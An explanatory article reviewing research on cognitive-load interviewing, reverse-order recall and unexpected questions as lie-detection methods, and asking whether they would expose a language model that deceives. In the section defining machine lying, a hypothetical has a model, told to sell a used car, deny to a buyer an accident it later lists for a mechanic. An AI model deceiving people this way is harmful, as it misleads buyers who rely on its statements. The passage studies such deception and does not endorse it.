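# Cognitive-load interviewing and whether a machine deceiver shares the limits it exploits

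## Lies, interviews and working memory

Cognitive-load interviewing is a group of questioning methods that try to expose liars by making lying harder. Psychologists have developed them since the mid-2000s, mainly for police and intelligence interviews. Typically, a suspect must invent an alibi while an interviewer listens. Suppose he spent Tuesday evening breaking into a warehouse. As he talks, he has to make up a place, some company, a reason for being there, and times that fit together. He also has to leave out what really happened, remember what he has already said, and watch the detective's face for signs of disbelief. An innocent suspect has less to do, because he only has to recall what he can of the evening and describe it.

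Cognitive-load interviewing tries to make lying harder without making truth-telling much harder, in the hope that liars and honest people will start to sound different. Do these methods help an interviewer tell lies from truths? And would they work on a deceiver with a different kind of mind, such as a language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots?

### Why people are poor at spotting lies

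People are poor at detecting lies without special methods. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, without training or equipment. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time. Half of the statements were lies in most of these studies, so guessing would have scored 50%. The judges also tended to believe the statements, recognising 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

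The 54% figure varies little across groups of judges. Bond and DePaulo had percentage scores for 292 groups, and fewer than one in seven averaged above 60%. Their data included 2,842 people whose occupations should have made them good at detecting lies, but they did no better than anyone else. Suspicion doesn't help much either. In studies where judges caught more of the lies, they also disbelieved more of the truths, which suggests that the groups differed mainly in how readily they judged someone to be lying. An accuracy of 54% is reliably better than chance, and the effect is a respectable size by the standards of social psychology, but it is of little use to a detective assessing one suspect's story.

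The two obvious explanations are that people look for the wrong things and that there is not much to see. A cue to deception is a feature of speech or behaviour that occurs at different rates in lies and in truths, and popular beliefs about cues are inaccurate. In a survey of 58 countries, the most common belief in 51 of them was that liars look away, but looking away is not a valid cue. If such beliefs were the whole problem, better teaching would fix it.

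Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested and rejected the idea that people misjudge lies because they rely on the wrong cues. They examined which cues went with a verdict of "lie", rather than which ones people say they look for. Eye contact mattered little. Judges were swayed far more by whether the speaker seemed incompetent or ambivalent, and by how much detail the story contained. The correlation between detail and a verdict of "lie" was −0.37. Liars do give less detail, but the correlation between detail and actual lying is only −0.20. The judges therefore mostly relied on the right cues, but those cues are only weakly related to lying.

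A correlation of −0.20 means that lying accounts for about 4% of the variation in how detailed statements are, and detail is one of the better cues. DePaulo and colleagues' *Cues to deception* (2003) combined 1,338 estimates covering 158 possible cues. Liars were somewhat less forthcoming and more tense than truth tellers, and their stories were less compelling and had fewer ordinary imperfections. Many of the behaviours had no discernible link with lying.

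Even these faint traces may be partly an artefact. *Lessons From Pinocchio* used simulations to show that small studies and journals' preference for positive results could have greatly inflated the published estimates. Brennen and Magnussen (2022) write in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* that, assuming only a slight publication bias, the published record looks much as it would if people could not use any cue to spot a lie.

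### From nervousness to designed questions

For most of the twentieth century, investigators who wanted to get better at detecting lies looked for signs of fear. In the Behavior Analysis Interview, a protocol that many American police forces use before an interrogation, interviewers watch for suspects who cross their legs, shift in their chairs or groom themselves. The firm that teaches it says more than 300,000 professionals have taken a course that includes it. When the psychologist Aldert Vrij and two co-authors tested the protocol in a laboratory, the liars crossed their legs and shifted posture less than the truth tellers.

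Vrij (2015), in *Deception Detection*, has a more basic objection to looking for nerves, which is that an innocent person who is afraid of not being believed will be nervous too. Nobody has found a question that makes liars nervous but leaves honest people calm. Vrij concedes that signs of hard thinking have the same defect, because truthful people sometimes have to think hard, but argues that interviewers can design questions that demand more thought from a liar than from a truth teller. Hartwig and Bond's results favour the same strategy, because if the natural differences between liars and truth tellers are too small to see, an interviewer gains more by enlarging them than by learning to look harder.

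Working memory is the small store in which a person holds and manipulates information for a few seconds while doing a task. Someone multiplying 23 by 7 in their head, for example, holds the result of 20 × 7 in working memory while calculating 3 × 7. Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on working memory and attention. According to Vrij, lying should raise this load because liars have to make up a story while suppressing the truth, which tends to come to mind automatically. They also monitor their own behavior and the interviewer's reactions more closely than truth-tellers do, because they are less likely to assume they will be believed.

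Interviewers could look for signs of this load, but *A cognitive load approach to lie detection* (Vrij, Fisher and colleagues, 2008) proposes that they also add to it. If lying already uses more of a person's limited mental capacity, a liar will have less left for an extra task, and the task should impair a liar's performance more than a truth-teller's.

Some lies are easy to tell. Bond and DePaulo describe a rival to the cognitive-load view, in which some everyday lies follow a script and take less effort than a meticulously truthful answer. A guilty suspect with a well-practiced story may have an easier time than an innocent one struggling to remember an ordinary day.

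### How researchers test a method

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers recruit volunteers, usually students, and randomly assign them to lie or tell the truth. The liars may commit a mock crime. In one study at a Swedish police academy, some volunteers stole a wallet from a briefcase and others did not. Other studies send people on a small mission or ask them to argue for an opinion they do not hold. Everyone then tries to convince an interviewer, who uses the method being tested with some of them and ordinary questions with the rest.

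Laboratory experiments are artificial, but they let researchers know who lied, which field studies seldom do. A study of the Behavior Analysis Interview with 60 real suspects reported 86% accuracy after excluding inconclusive cases, but the researchers had incontrovertible evidence of guilt or innocence in only two of the 60. Vrij reasonably calls such results "simply unreliable". Random assignment also guards against bias from any differences between people who choose to lie and people who do not. However, laboratory liars lie because a researcher asked them to, and they face no serious consequences if they fail.

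Researchers score these experiments in two ways, and confusing them leads to misreading the results. Observer accuracy is the share of truths and lies that human judges classify correctly, and the 54% baseline is one such figure. Classification accuracy is the share of statements that a statistical formula classifies correctly. Coders count features in the transcripts, such as details or mentions of time and place, and the formula weights those counts in whatever way best separates the liars from the truth tellers.

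Researchers often choose the best formula and test it on the same statements, so its measured accuracy partly reflects accidents of that sample. Kleinberg, Arntz and Verschuere (2019), in *Being accurate about accuracy in verbal deception detection*, found this practice in 81% of recent studies that reported an accuracy rate. In their simulations, a formula using 19 cues unrelated to lying could appear up to 84% accurate with 40 participants. For cues as weak as the real ones and samples of the usual size, the inflation averaged 12 percentage points. By that estimate, if a study of 80 people reports 75% accuracy, the true figure may be about 63%.

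Researchers can easily correct for this by fitting the formula to all the statements except one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating the process for every statement. Kleinberg and colleagues did this with data for Scientific Content Analysis, a commercial technique for analysing written statements that has little scientific support. Its accuracy fell from 62%, significantly better than chance, to 51%, no better than guessing.

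The psychologist ten Brinke and colleagues combined speech and facial cues into a set that could identify deceptive public appeals with 90% accuracy. According to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*, the findings did not hold when ten Brinke tested them on new cases.

A classification accuracy of 70% and the 54% baseline measure different things, so the 16-point difference between them is not a gain. Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018) insisted on keeping the two measures separate in *A critical look at meta‐analytic evidence for the cognitive approach*, part of a continuing dispute over how much the newer methods add.

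### Three weaknesses

Suppose that a method does catch liars. It may do so by exploiting any of three quite different weaknesses.

One weakness is limited processing. The suspect cannot keep the whole story in mind while doing something else difficult. Interviewers target this with reverse-order recall, in which they ask the suspect to recount events from last to first.

Another is lack of preparation. Liars who expect an interview rehearse for it, which helps because planned lies contain fewer cues to deception than spontaneous ones. But they are unlikely to have prepared for an unexpected question, which a truth teller can answer from memory. If the warehouse burglar claims to have been in a restaurant with a friend, the detective might ask which of them sat nearer the door.

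Finally, a liar does not know what the interviewer knows. The burglar cannot work out whether a camera filmed him on the way to the warehouse, however quickly he thinks. Interviewers trained in the strategic use of evidence exploit this by asking a suspect about matters on which they hold evidence before revealing it.

Brennen and Magnussen sort the methods differently, by whether the interviewer analyses a statement as given, changes the way the suspect produces it, or compares it with independent information. This scheme is sensible for police officers, but it groups reverse-order recall with unexpected questions, and a deceiver could be vulnerable to one but not the other.

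The weaknesses these interviews exploit are hard to separate in people. An unprepared liar has to invent an answer on the spot, which takes up working memory, so an unexpected question may succeed partly because processing is limited. The cues to lying do not separate them either. Liars give fewer details than truth tellers, but perhaps not because details are hard to make up. In *Verbal Lie Detection*, Vrij, Granhag and colleagues (2022) describe an experiment in which truth tellers and liars went on the same mission, and the liars had to lie only about the reason for it. The interviewer never asked about the reason, so the liars could have answered every question fully and truthfully, but they still gave fewer details.

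The liars had nothing to invent, so a failure of invention cannot explain the result. Caution is a better candidate. Many liars deliberately keep their stories simple, partly because an investigator might check any extra detail, so what looks like an overloaded memory can be a deliberate choice. In a related experiment, where the liars had to leave out one part of the mission, they were more likely than truth tellers to report this strategy, and people who reported it gave fewer details.

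Anyone who wants to use an interviewing method on a different kind of mind needs to know why it works. A method that relies on a small working memory may fail against a deceiver with a large one, but not knowing the evidence is a problem for any deceiver who has not seen the case file.

### What it means for a language model to lie

A language model computes what is likely to come next in a stretch of text. It builds an answer one token at a time, each token being a word or a fragment of a word. To produce each token, it can draw on what training has stored in its numerical settings and on its context window, which is the text it can consult at that point, including the conversation so far. Many recent models also write a reasoning trace for themselves before the visible answer, and developers count its length in reasoning tokens. A model lies when it states something that it elsewhere shows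 it takes to be false. A model that gives the wrong date for a battle every time anyone asks is mistaken rather than lying, because none of its answers show that it takes the date to be false. But suppose a model has a used car's service history in its context window and an instruction to sell the car. It tells a buyer that the car has never been in an accident, then lists a collision when asked to summarise the same history for a mechanic. Its answer to the buyer is a lie in this sense, whether or not a program can have beliefs or intentions.

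## The view that lying overloads working memory

Vrij, Fisher and colleagues based their method on the claims that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth and that adding to this effort makes liars easier to spot. Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues point out in *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (2018) that researchers have used "cognitive load" to refer to both the theory and the technique. This makes it easy to mistake evidence for the first claim for evidence for the second, which has much weaker support.

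### The work that goes into a lie

*Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* (Walczyk, Igou and colleagues, 2013) describes lying as a series of steps. When a detective asks the warehouse burglar where he was at nine on Tuesday evening, the question activates the true answer in his long-term memory, usually automatically. He weighs that answer and his situation, and decides whether to lie. If he decides to lie, he has to hold back the true answer while he constructs a false one that is plausible and coherent. An honest suspect can go almost straight from remembering to answering.

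There is some evidence for each of these steps. In Walczyk's experiments, people who answered questions deceptively reported that the truth came to mind involuntarily and interfered with the lie. Having to decide whether to lie and making up the answer both added to the effort. People had the most trouble lying about truths they were well practised in telling. Walczyk and colleagues compare this to the Stroop test, in which people are slow to name the colour of a word's ink when the word spells a different colour.

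Holding back the truth may also get harder the busier a person is. Sporer (2016), in *Deception and Cognitive Load*, explains this with Wegner's theory of unwanted thoughts. Trying not to think about something takes effort because the person has to keep directing attention elsewhere. Meanwhile, a background process uses almost no effort to check whether the unwanted thought has appeared, and this checking keeps the thought easy to bring to mind. A second task disrupts the effortful process first. In one of the experiments behind the theory, volunteers tried to hold a pendulum steady while counting back from 1,000 in threes, and the counting made unwanted movements more frequent. By the same reasoning, a burglar struggling with a hard question is more likely to blurt out something about the warehouse.

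Sporer argues that liars build a false story from whatever knowledge and memories they have. A burglar who claims to have eaten in a restaurant can draw on his general knowledge that such an evening involves a menu, a waiter and a bill. The result tends to be typical and rather bare, because it lacks the oddities of a real evening. In one study that Sporer describes, raters found invented accounts of important life events more abstract than real ones, by about half a standard deviation. Liars can do better by borrowing from real memories. When Sporer and a colleague asked people to invent an account of a driving test, many admitted afterwards that they had used their own driving lessons, although the instructions were to invent freely.

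Constructing a lie seems to use up working memory. *Lie construction affects information storage under high memory load condition* describes an experiment that varied how much people had to keep in mind for an upcoming lie and tracked a brain signal that indicates how much they were storing. People had room for both the information and the lie when there was little to remember, but when there was a lot, constructing the lie pushed some of the stored information out.

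After answering, the burglar still has to avoid contradicting himself or anything the detective may already know, while watching himself and the detective. Walczyk and colleagues review theories according to which a person with too many such tasks eventually stops attending to one of them and shows signs of lying, such as a fidgeting hand, a slip of the tongue or a long pause.

Sporer fits all this into a well-known model of working memory by the psychologist Alan Baddeley. The model has one store for words and sounds, another for images, and a third that binds material from different sources into episodes. A "central executive" directs attention among them, fetches material from long-term memory and controls action. Sporer's version can therefore cover movement as well as speech. If one limited system controls both what liars say and how they move their hands, an overloaded liar might lose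 control of either.

Sporer and Walczyk disagree about why liars and truth tellers differ. Walczyk attributes much of the extra effort of lying to suppressing the truth. But some lies, such as a boast about something that never happened, involve no truth to suppress. Sporer therefore puts more weight on the advantage of having lived through an event, which leaves many connected memories that almost any question can prompt. In the driving-test study, the liars had not yet taken the test, so they had nothing to suppress, and they had a chance to prepare. They still took substantially longer than people who had taken it to answer three of the four follow-up questions, though the sample was small. If Sporer is right, liars and truth tellers differ partly because remembering is quick, and anything that slows remembering will make them more alike.

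Both accounts allow for lies that take little mental effort. Walczyk and colleagues note that someone who has rehearsed a lie has to remember to lie and recall the answer, which is easier than deciding to lie and constructing an answer on the spot.

### Measuring the cost

Psychologists suspected that lying takes mental effort long before anyone proposed interviews that would increase it. In 1981 Zuckerman and colleagues attributed liars' behaviour to general arousal, emotions such as guilt and anxiety, mental effort, and attempts to control their own behaviour. The mental effort should produce signs such as slower answers and wider pupils. An interviewer who follows this theory asks ordinary questions and looks for those signs. Vrij, Fisher and colleagues wanted interviewers to also make lying harder, so that the signs would be stronger.

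Researchers had good reason to want bigger signs of lying, because the delay before an answer is almost useless in ordinary interviews. In *Lying Takes Time*, Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues (2017) cite two older reviews of interview studies, which found average differences in delay between liars and truth tellers of 0.13 and 0.02 standard deviations, neither statistically significant. They attribute these results to poor measurement, noting that researchers often used stopwatches, asked few questions and let people take their time.

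Newer experiments use a computer and ask for many quick answers. In the Sheffield Lie Test, for example, a participant might lie when a question appears in blue and tell the truth when it appears in yellow. Each participant answers the same questions both truthfully and falsely, so researchers can compare a person's lies with their own truthful answers. Suchotzki and colleagues pooled 114 studies of this general kind, with 3,307 participants, and found that lies took longer. In the 90 studies with usable averages, the delay was 115 milliseconds. It was 180 milliseconds in the Sheffield test and 49 in the Concealed Information Test. In the latter, people see a personally meaningful item, such as their own name, among items that mean nothing to them, and deny recognising it.

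As a standardised effect size, the difference was 1.26. There were signs that studies with small effects had gone unpublished, and when Suchotzki and colleagues filled in 23 presumed missing studies, the figure fell to 1.05. Psychologists conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. But the number needs some care, because of how the researchers calculated it:

d = (average time for lies − average time for truths) ÷ (standard deviation of the difference between them)

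People who are slow to lie are also slow to tell the truth. The two times correlated at about 0.88 in most types of test, so the difference between them varies much less from person to person than the times themselves do. If lies and truths are equally variable, the standard deviation of the difference is √(2 × (1 − 0.88)), or 0.49, times the standard deviation of the times. An effect of 1.05 is therefore only about half a standard deviation when measured against the ordinary variation in how fast people answer. A difference that size is useful to a researcher with dozens of timed answers from the same person, but not to a detective who hears one suspect pause once.

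People can also hide the delay if they know about it. Suchotzki and colleagues separately pooled 17 studies in which participants learned how the test worked or how to beat it, for instance by answering more slowly when they told the truth. The effect dropped to 0.13 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

Lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, at least when people give short, quick answers. This result is solid and agrees with other evidence. People say they find lying harder. Brain scans show more activity during lies in frontal regions that are also active during other complex tasks, while no region is consistently more active when people tell the truth.

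### Telling the story backwards

The best-known way to add to that mental load is reverse-order recall. A detective might ask the burglar to start with the moment he got home on Tuesday and work back to the moment he left his job. An honest man can rely on memory, since getting off the bus reminds him of waiting for it in the rain, and before that of paying for dinner. The burglar has only a sequence he made up, probably in forward order. He has to hold one part of it in mind, work out what must have come before, and check that the times still fit, on top of everything else lying requires. Vrij and colleagues expected this extra strain to be noticeable.

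Sporer notes that the instruction to recount events in reverse order comes from the cognitive interview, a method for questioning witnesses, whose developers included it to help people remember more. So from the beginning there were two reasons to expect reverse order to separate liars from truth tellers. It might overload liars, or it might help truth tellers remember more.

In 2008 Vrij and colleagues tested this view with 80 mock suspects, who lied or told the truth, some of them recounting events in reverse order. The results seemed to support it. When Sporer recalculated the effects, most of those in the reverse-order interviews were rather large. In these interviews, truth tellers mentioned more things they had heard, tied their accounts more firmly to times and places, and spoke faster. Liars hesitated more, made more speech errors and blinked more. In the interviews without reverse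 order, only three of the nine reported measures differed between liars and truth tellers, and one of those differences was the opposite of what was predicted, because liars described more sounds.

Fifty-five police officers then judged some of the interviews. They caught 42% of the lies in the ordinary interviews and 60% in the reverse-order ones. Liars who told the story backwards seemed to them to be thinking harder.

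Sporer objects that the researchers in this study collected 16 measures but gave data for only nine, the ones on which reversing the story had at least a marginally significant effect in the predicted direction. Leaving out the other seven makes the technique look more dependable than it may have been. Sporer also objects that liars moved their legs and feet more in the reverse-order interviews, whereas supporters of the load approach generally expect hard thinking to keep people still. The officers thought these liars looked nervous as well as thoughtful. Sporer suggests that a liar with a full working memory has less capacity left for hiding nerves. Load would then still play a role, but the officers would have been partly seeing anxiety, which innocent people also feel.

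A second study tried to make the odd request more natural by asking about routes. In Vrij, Leal and colleagues' *Imposing cognitive load to elicit cues to deceit* (2012), 31 professionals went on a mission, then told the truth to "friendly" agents and lied to "hostile" ones. They described their route both forwards and backwards. The backward descriptions contained more prominent cues to deceit, and 68 observers who read transcripts detected deception better from them. The observers rated the statements on a scale, so the study has no percentage to compare with the 60% from 2008. The researchers recommended the technique as a tool for detecting deceit.

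### When the technique failed

In *A reverse order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions*, Fenn, McGuire and colleagues (2015) tested reverse-order interviewing on plans instead of past events, since border guards and airport staff often want to know what someone is about to do. Nineteen students had ten minutes to plan a trip to a library. The truth tellers were going to find a book and a periodical, while the liars were going to steal them and could use some of the time to prepare a cover story. Someone stopped each student on the way, and an interviewer asked about their plans, either in order or in reverse. Then 145 people watched videos of the interviews online.

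| Order of the account | Truths judged correctly | Lies judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards | 47% | 36% |
| Backwards | 37% | 40% |

The loss of accuracy on truths was statistically significant, but the small gain on lies was not. The observers had become more likely to say "lie" whether or not the speaker was lying. This kind of shift catches more liars even if observers are no better at telling them from honest people, so the jump from 42% to 60% in 2008 is weak evidence of improvement by itself.

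Reversing the account seems to have burdened the truth tellers more than the liars, who were its intended target. Observers thought the truth tellers were thinking harder than the liars, and the reversal widened that difference. A second set of observers, who did not know the study was about lying, rated the truth tellers as more anxious and as struggling more when they spoke in reverse, but saw no such change in the liars. The students' own ratings of difficulty fit this pattern. On a seven-point scale, the truth tellers' average rose from 2.2 to 3.8 and the liars' only from 3.4 to 3.6.

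This experiment is weak evidence because each condition had only four or five interviewees. One awkward honest student could have changed the result, and adding more observers would not fix that. Plans are also a hard case for the load approach. Fenn and colleagues argue that imagining a future event takes effort even when the intention is real, because a person has to assemble it from pieces of past experience. Asking for an account in reverse order may therefore help expose lies about memories but not about plans.

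Brimbal, Jones and Quinby (2025), in *Does telling a story in reverse elicit cues to deceit?*, ran a more direct test by repeating the study of routes. Their paper, first published online in 2023, was a registered replication. In this format, reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect data, so a disappointing result cannot count against publication. Meijer and Verschuere (2025), in *Editorial to special issue on direct replications in legal and criminological psychology*, explain that the journal had asked for such work because replications in the field were rare. Outside the special issue, they found only one article in the journal with the word "replication" in its title.

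Brimbal and colleagues interviewed people twice about a mission, once lying and once telling the truth, and each time had them recount it in both chronological and reverse order. People gave more detail and sounded more plausible when telling the truth. Reverse order did not increase those differences, either on the original cues or on others the researchers added. In a second experiment, people read transcripts or watched videos and judged who was lying. The order of the story affected some yes-or-no verdicts on truth tellers but did not improve overall accuracy.

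In a reply, Vrij and Leal (2023), who both worked on the 2012 study, concede that the original effects were "rather weak", so a replication always had a fair chance of failing. They also suggest that the new study might have missed a real effect because its participants were less motivated than the professionals in the 2012 study, and because its observers worked online and nobody checked whether they were paying attention.

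The complaint about attention is reasonable, but it can explain only the second experiment. In the first, Brimbal and colleagues counted cues in the interviews themselves and still didn't find the predicted pattern. Motivation could matter more. Vrij and Leal argue that truth tellers try to tell everything, which takes considerable effort, especially when recounting events backwards. Those who don't care enough to make that effort say less and sound more like liars. This is plausible, but it is an odd defence of the overload theory, because it makes the result depend on how hard honest people try and has little to do with liars running out of working memory.

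Vrij and Leal agree with Brimbal and colleagues that reverse order is not useful for imposing load, and say that Vrij had reached the same view by 2016, partly because the accuracy rates were low. They still use the instruction as a memory aid. After someone has told a story once or twice, the interviewer asks for it again in reverse. Truth tellers often remember something more when they go through the event from a new direction, while liars who want to keep things simple add less. Vrij and Leal cite several studies that found this difference. Reverse order may therefore have a future as a memory aid, the purpose for which it was first used in police interviewing.

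### Does added load widen the gap?

Recalling events in reverse order is a messy test of the overload theory, because it changes how people search their memories as well as how mentally busy they are. A secondary task, such as keeping a car's number plate in mind or maintaining eye contact while talking, is a cleaner one. Vrij and Leal have studied both tasks but recommend neither, because they found no particularly strong differences between liars and truth tellers and do not think such instructions are feasible in real interviews.

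Vrij and Leal came closest to success with forced turn-taking, in which the interviewer questions two people together, interrupts one mid-story and tells the other to continue. Honest pairs carried on fluently, while lying pairs waited longer and were more likely to begin by repeating what their partner had just said. Observers who knew to look for these signs were right 76.7% of the time. But working memory alone is unlikely to explain this result. Two people who spent an evening together can each continue the story from memory, whereas two liars can rely only on what they agreed in advance, so the interruptions may expose the parts they never discussed.

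Verschuere and colleagues gathered 21 timed experiments, with 792 participants, in which people gave true and false answers while researchers varied the cognitive load. In 12 of the experiments, the load was a secondary task, such as remembering a string of letters. The rest used burdens such as time pressure, lost sleep and questions in a foreign language.

The overload theory predicts that load should slow lies more than truths, widening the gap between them. In the pooled studies, lies took about as long with load (1,201 milliseconds) as without it (1,205), while truths slowed from 1,019 milliseconds to 1,054. The gap therefore shrank from 186 milliseconds to 147, and the standardised difference between lies and truths fell from 1.45 to 1.28. When Verschuere and colleagues compared the two conditions study by study, they found that load reduced the standardised difference by 0.18, a small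 but statistically significant amount.

Lying is clearly more demanding than telling the truth in both conditions, as the first claim requires. The studies don't support the second claim, that load widens the gap between the two. Only two of the 21 studies found that load significantly widened it, while eight found that load narrowed it. No type of load widened the gap reliably, and secondary tasks had an average effect of −0.13, which is not distinguishable from zero.

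Results varied too much between studies to conclude that load generally makes liars harder to spot. The narrowing was strongest in the 11 unpublished studies and in the three that used a foreign language, while the ten published studies showed no effect. Verschuere and colleagues doubt that the unpublished work was simply worse, because a prominent journal accepted three of those studies while the team was finishing its own paper. They suspect that researchers were slow to submit, or journals slow to accept, results that went against the prevailing view.

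None of these participants was telling a long story to a detective, and load might still help detect lies in ways that response times don't measure. Verschuere and colleagues mention that a liar could do worse on the secondary task. An interviewer who asked the burglar to remember a number plate, for example, might learn more from whether he forgot it than from how he told his story.

In *Reaction Time as an Actual and a Perceived Cue to Deception*, Brennan and Hutchison (2025) had students answer personal questions aloud while remembering a pattern of dots in a grid, either four in a line or six scattered about. Among the first 75 students, lies were slower than truths by 181 milliseconds with the easy pattern and 353 with the hard one. The wider gap is weak support for the overload theory, because lies hardly slowed under the heavier load. Most of the change came from faster truths, which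 the theory gives no reason to expect. When Brennan and Hutchison repeated the experiment with 155 students and a tighter procedure, lies were again slower, but load no longer widened the gap, which was 455 milliseconds with the easy pattern and 436 with the hard one. In *Both High Cognitive Load and Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation*, another experimental study, high load made true and false responses more similar.

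The best remaining evidence for the overload theory concerns differences between people. Brennan and Hutchison describe an earlier experiment in which Maldonado and colleagues measured participants' working memory before having them lie. When the load was heavier, observers could more easily tell whether participants with less working memory were lying. Some liars may well run short of capacity, even if nobody has found a task that reliably causes this without also hampering honest people.

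### Why truth tellers suffer too

The overload theory assumes that telling the truth leaves plenty of working memory free. That is nearly right for a question such as "Is your name Anna?" but less so for recalling an ordinary evening several weeks ago. Sporer cites studies in which eyewitnesses remembered more with their eyes closed, presumably because they had less to attend to. Giving witnesses more to attend to should therefore make them remember less. Sporer also warns that reverse-order recall can introduce errors into honest accounts. An innocent suspect who hesitates, leaves something out and goes back to correct it will look much like the liar the theory describes.

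Verschuere and colleagues compare the truth to a fast car and a lie to a slow one. The fast car arrives first on an open road, but in a traffic jam both move at the same slow speed. They admit that this is speculative. It fits their figures, in which load slowed truthful answers but not lies, and it fits Sporer's view that much of the difference in speed between the two comes from how quickly people can retrieve something that really happened.

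Added cognitive load may even help liars. Verschuere and colleagues point out that a secondary task lets liars turn their attention away from the awkward questions, and that doing mental arithmetic is an established way to beat a polygraph test. Liars can also choose how much work to do. According to Vrij and Leal, honest people try to tell everything, while liars keep their stories simple. A liar asked to recount events in reverse order therefore has less to rearrange than an honest suspect does.

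A liar may have practised his story. In Fenn and colleagues' library experiment, the liars reported preparing for the interview more than the truth tellers did (an average of 3.8 against 2.3). The truth tellers had no reason to prepare, since they were going to do exactly what they said. When the interviewer asked for the plan in reverse, the liars at least had a story ready to start from.

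## The view that liars fail where they have not prepared

The would-be thieves in Fenn and colleagues' library experiment had a story ready when the interviewer stopped them, and most real suspects will have one too. But CREST, a British research centre on security threats, points out in its guide for interviewers that rehearsing answers works only if the liar guesses the questions correctly. An interviewer can therefore ask about something that a truth teller can recall but a liar has not planned for.

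### Choosing the question

Most unexpected questions don't help expose a liar. Suppose a burglar claims he was at a restaurant, and a detective asks what colour the waiter's shoes were. He can say he didn't notice, and an honest diner would probably say the same. A good question is about something outside the rehearsed story, but central enough that anyone who was there would remember it, so that "I don't know" sounds odd. "What did you eat?" is central and easy for an honest person to answer, but any competent liar will have thought of it.

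Questions about space and time often meet these conditions. Someone who really ate in the restaurant can say where he sat in relation to the front door, and roughly how long the food took to arrive. Planning is another common subject. *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* (Parkhouse and Ormerod, 2018) describes research suggesting that people with a cover story prepare to say what they intend to do, but not how they came to plan it. A liar who claims to be going shopping may have a list of things to buy but no answer when asked in what order he planned to buy them. In one experiment, truth tellers gave more detail than liars about their planning, but not about their intentions.

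To test for a false identity, an interviewer can ask for facts that follow from those on the identity document. *The detection of faked identity using unexpected questions and choice reaction times* gives the examples of a star sign and a postcode. People know their own without thinking, while an impostor may have learned only the date of birth and the address.

### Two people who say they had lunch

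Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009) tested unexpected questions in *Outsmarting the Liars*, with pairs of people who said they had eaten lunch together in a restaurant. Some pairs had, and others were lying. The interviewer saw each person alone and began with questions a liar would expect, such as what the pair had done in the restaurant. The interviewer then asked about space and time, including where they had sat and how long they had waited for their food, and asked each person to draw the layout of the restaurant.

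Lying partners agreed with each other about as well as honest partners did on the expected questions, but less well on the unexpected ones. Using agreement on the unexpected questions, Vrij and colleagues could classify up to 80% of the liars and truth tellers correctly, with the drawings giving the best results. That figure is the highest of several classification accuracies, so a detective who tried the same thing should expect to do worse.

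Interviewing two partners separately can reveal a false answer that a single interview would miss. If the burglar says he sat by the window, the detective cannot tell whether that is true and can only judge whether the answer sounds thin or hesitant. If the friend in the next room says they sat at the back, the detective knows that at least one of them is wrong, without needing to know the restaurant or have a theory about how liars talk.

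The comparison also gets stronger with each question. Suppose the detective asks five questions, each with two equally likely answers, and the liars guess independently. They have a 1 in 32 chance of agreeing on all five. Real liars will do better, because some answers are more natural than others, and partners who think alike (two copies of a language model, say) will tend to guess alike. Honest partners will sometimes disagree. If they match on each question 95% of the time, they will match on all five 77% of the time, so a detective who required perfect agreement would disbelieve nearly a quarter of them.

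Interviewers can allow for poor memories by comparing how well a pair agrees on expected questions with how well the same pair agrees on unexpected ones. In *Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool*, Vrij, Leal and Fisher (2018) explain that honest partners agree about equally well on both, whereas lying partners agree better on the expected questions. An honest couple with poor memories should therefore be vague on both kinds of question.

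The result has some support beyond the restaurant study. Bogaard, van der Mark and Meijer tested 232 people in groups of two or four, who had either an innocent plan or a cover story (*Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, 2019). The liars were as consistent with each other as the truth tellers were on expected questions, but less consistent on unexpected ones.

### Asking the same person twice

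A suspect without a partner can still contradict himself. But in several experiments liars were about as consistent across interviews as truth tellers, even though investigators often treat a changed story as a sign of lying. The usual explanation is that liars try to repeat what they said before, while honest people go back to their memories, which change a little each time.

Masip, Martínez and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews*, used interviews from an earlier experiment that had tried to make this repetition difficult. Twenty-four innocent volunteers carried out four tasks with an experimenter. Another 24 committed a mock crime and had to claim they had done those tasks instead. To build their alibis, the guilty volunteers could ask the experimenter anything about the tasks, and mostly asked about the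 main points.

An interviewer then asked each volunteer 16 short questions. Half were about central matters, such as what the first task was, and half about peripheral ones, such as how many chairs were in the office. The interviewer held a stopwatch and warned that slow answers could suggest lying. A week later, without notice, the volunteers had to answer the same questions again.

The liars contradicted themselves more often than the truth tellers did. They also gave more evasive answers, which contained no information, such as "I don't remember" or, when asked which wall the poster was on, "There was no poster."

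Masip and colleagues gave 475 students and 142 Spanish police officers transcripts of both interviews, side by side. Those who received no advice on what to look for judged 76% and 77% of the suspects correctly. This is observer accuracy, so it can be compared with the usual 54%. The interviewers who had questioned these suspects also scored 54%, but each had seen a given suspect only once and so could not compare two interviews.

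Other judges counted particular cues, with results between 60% and 93%:

| What the judges used | Students | Police officers |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency on all questions | 65% | 60% |
| Consistency on central questions | 74% | 72% |
| No instructions | 76% | 77% |
| Evasive answers | 87% | 85% |
| Consistency and evasive answers | 88% | 93% |

The highest figures are probably inflated, because the judges who counted cues applied cut-off scores that the researchers had derived from these same 48 suspects. A detective with a new case would not know what cut-off to use. The uninstructed student judges used no cut-off, which makes their 76% more informative, although they were helped by seeing a dozen suspects who all claimed to have done the same tasks. About 15% of these judges said they had compared suspects with one another, but excluding them made almost no difference.

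Judges who carefully counted inconsistencies did worse than judges with no instructions, mainly because they misjudged truth tellers. After a week, honest people had apparently forgotten how many chairs there were, and these judges held that against them. Evasive answers can mislead in the same way outside the laboratory. Masip and colleagues warn that "I don't know" can indicate lying only when nearly every honest witness would know the answer, and that suspects with memory problems or low intelligence are at particular risk of being misjudged. They consider it premature to use the method in practice.

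### Three minutes at the airport

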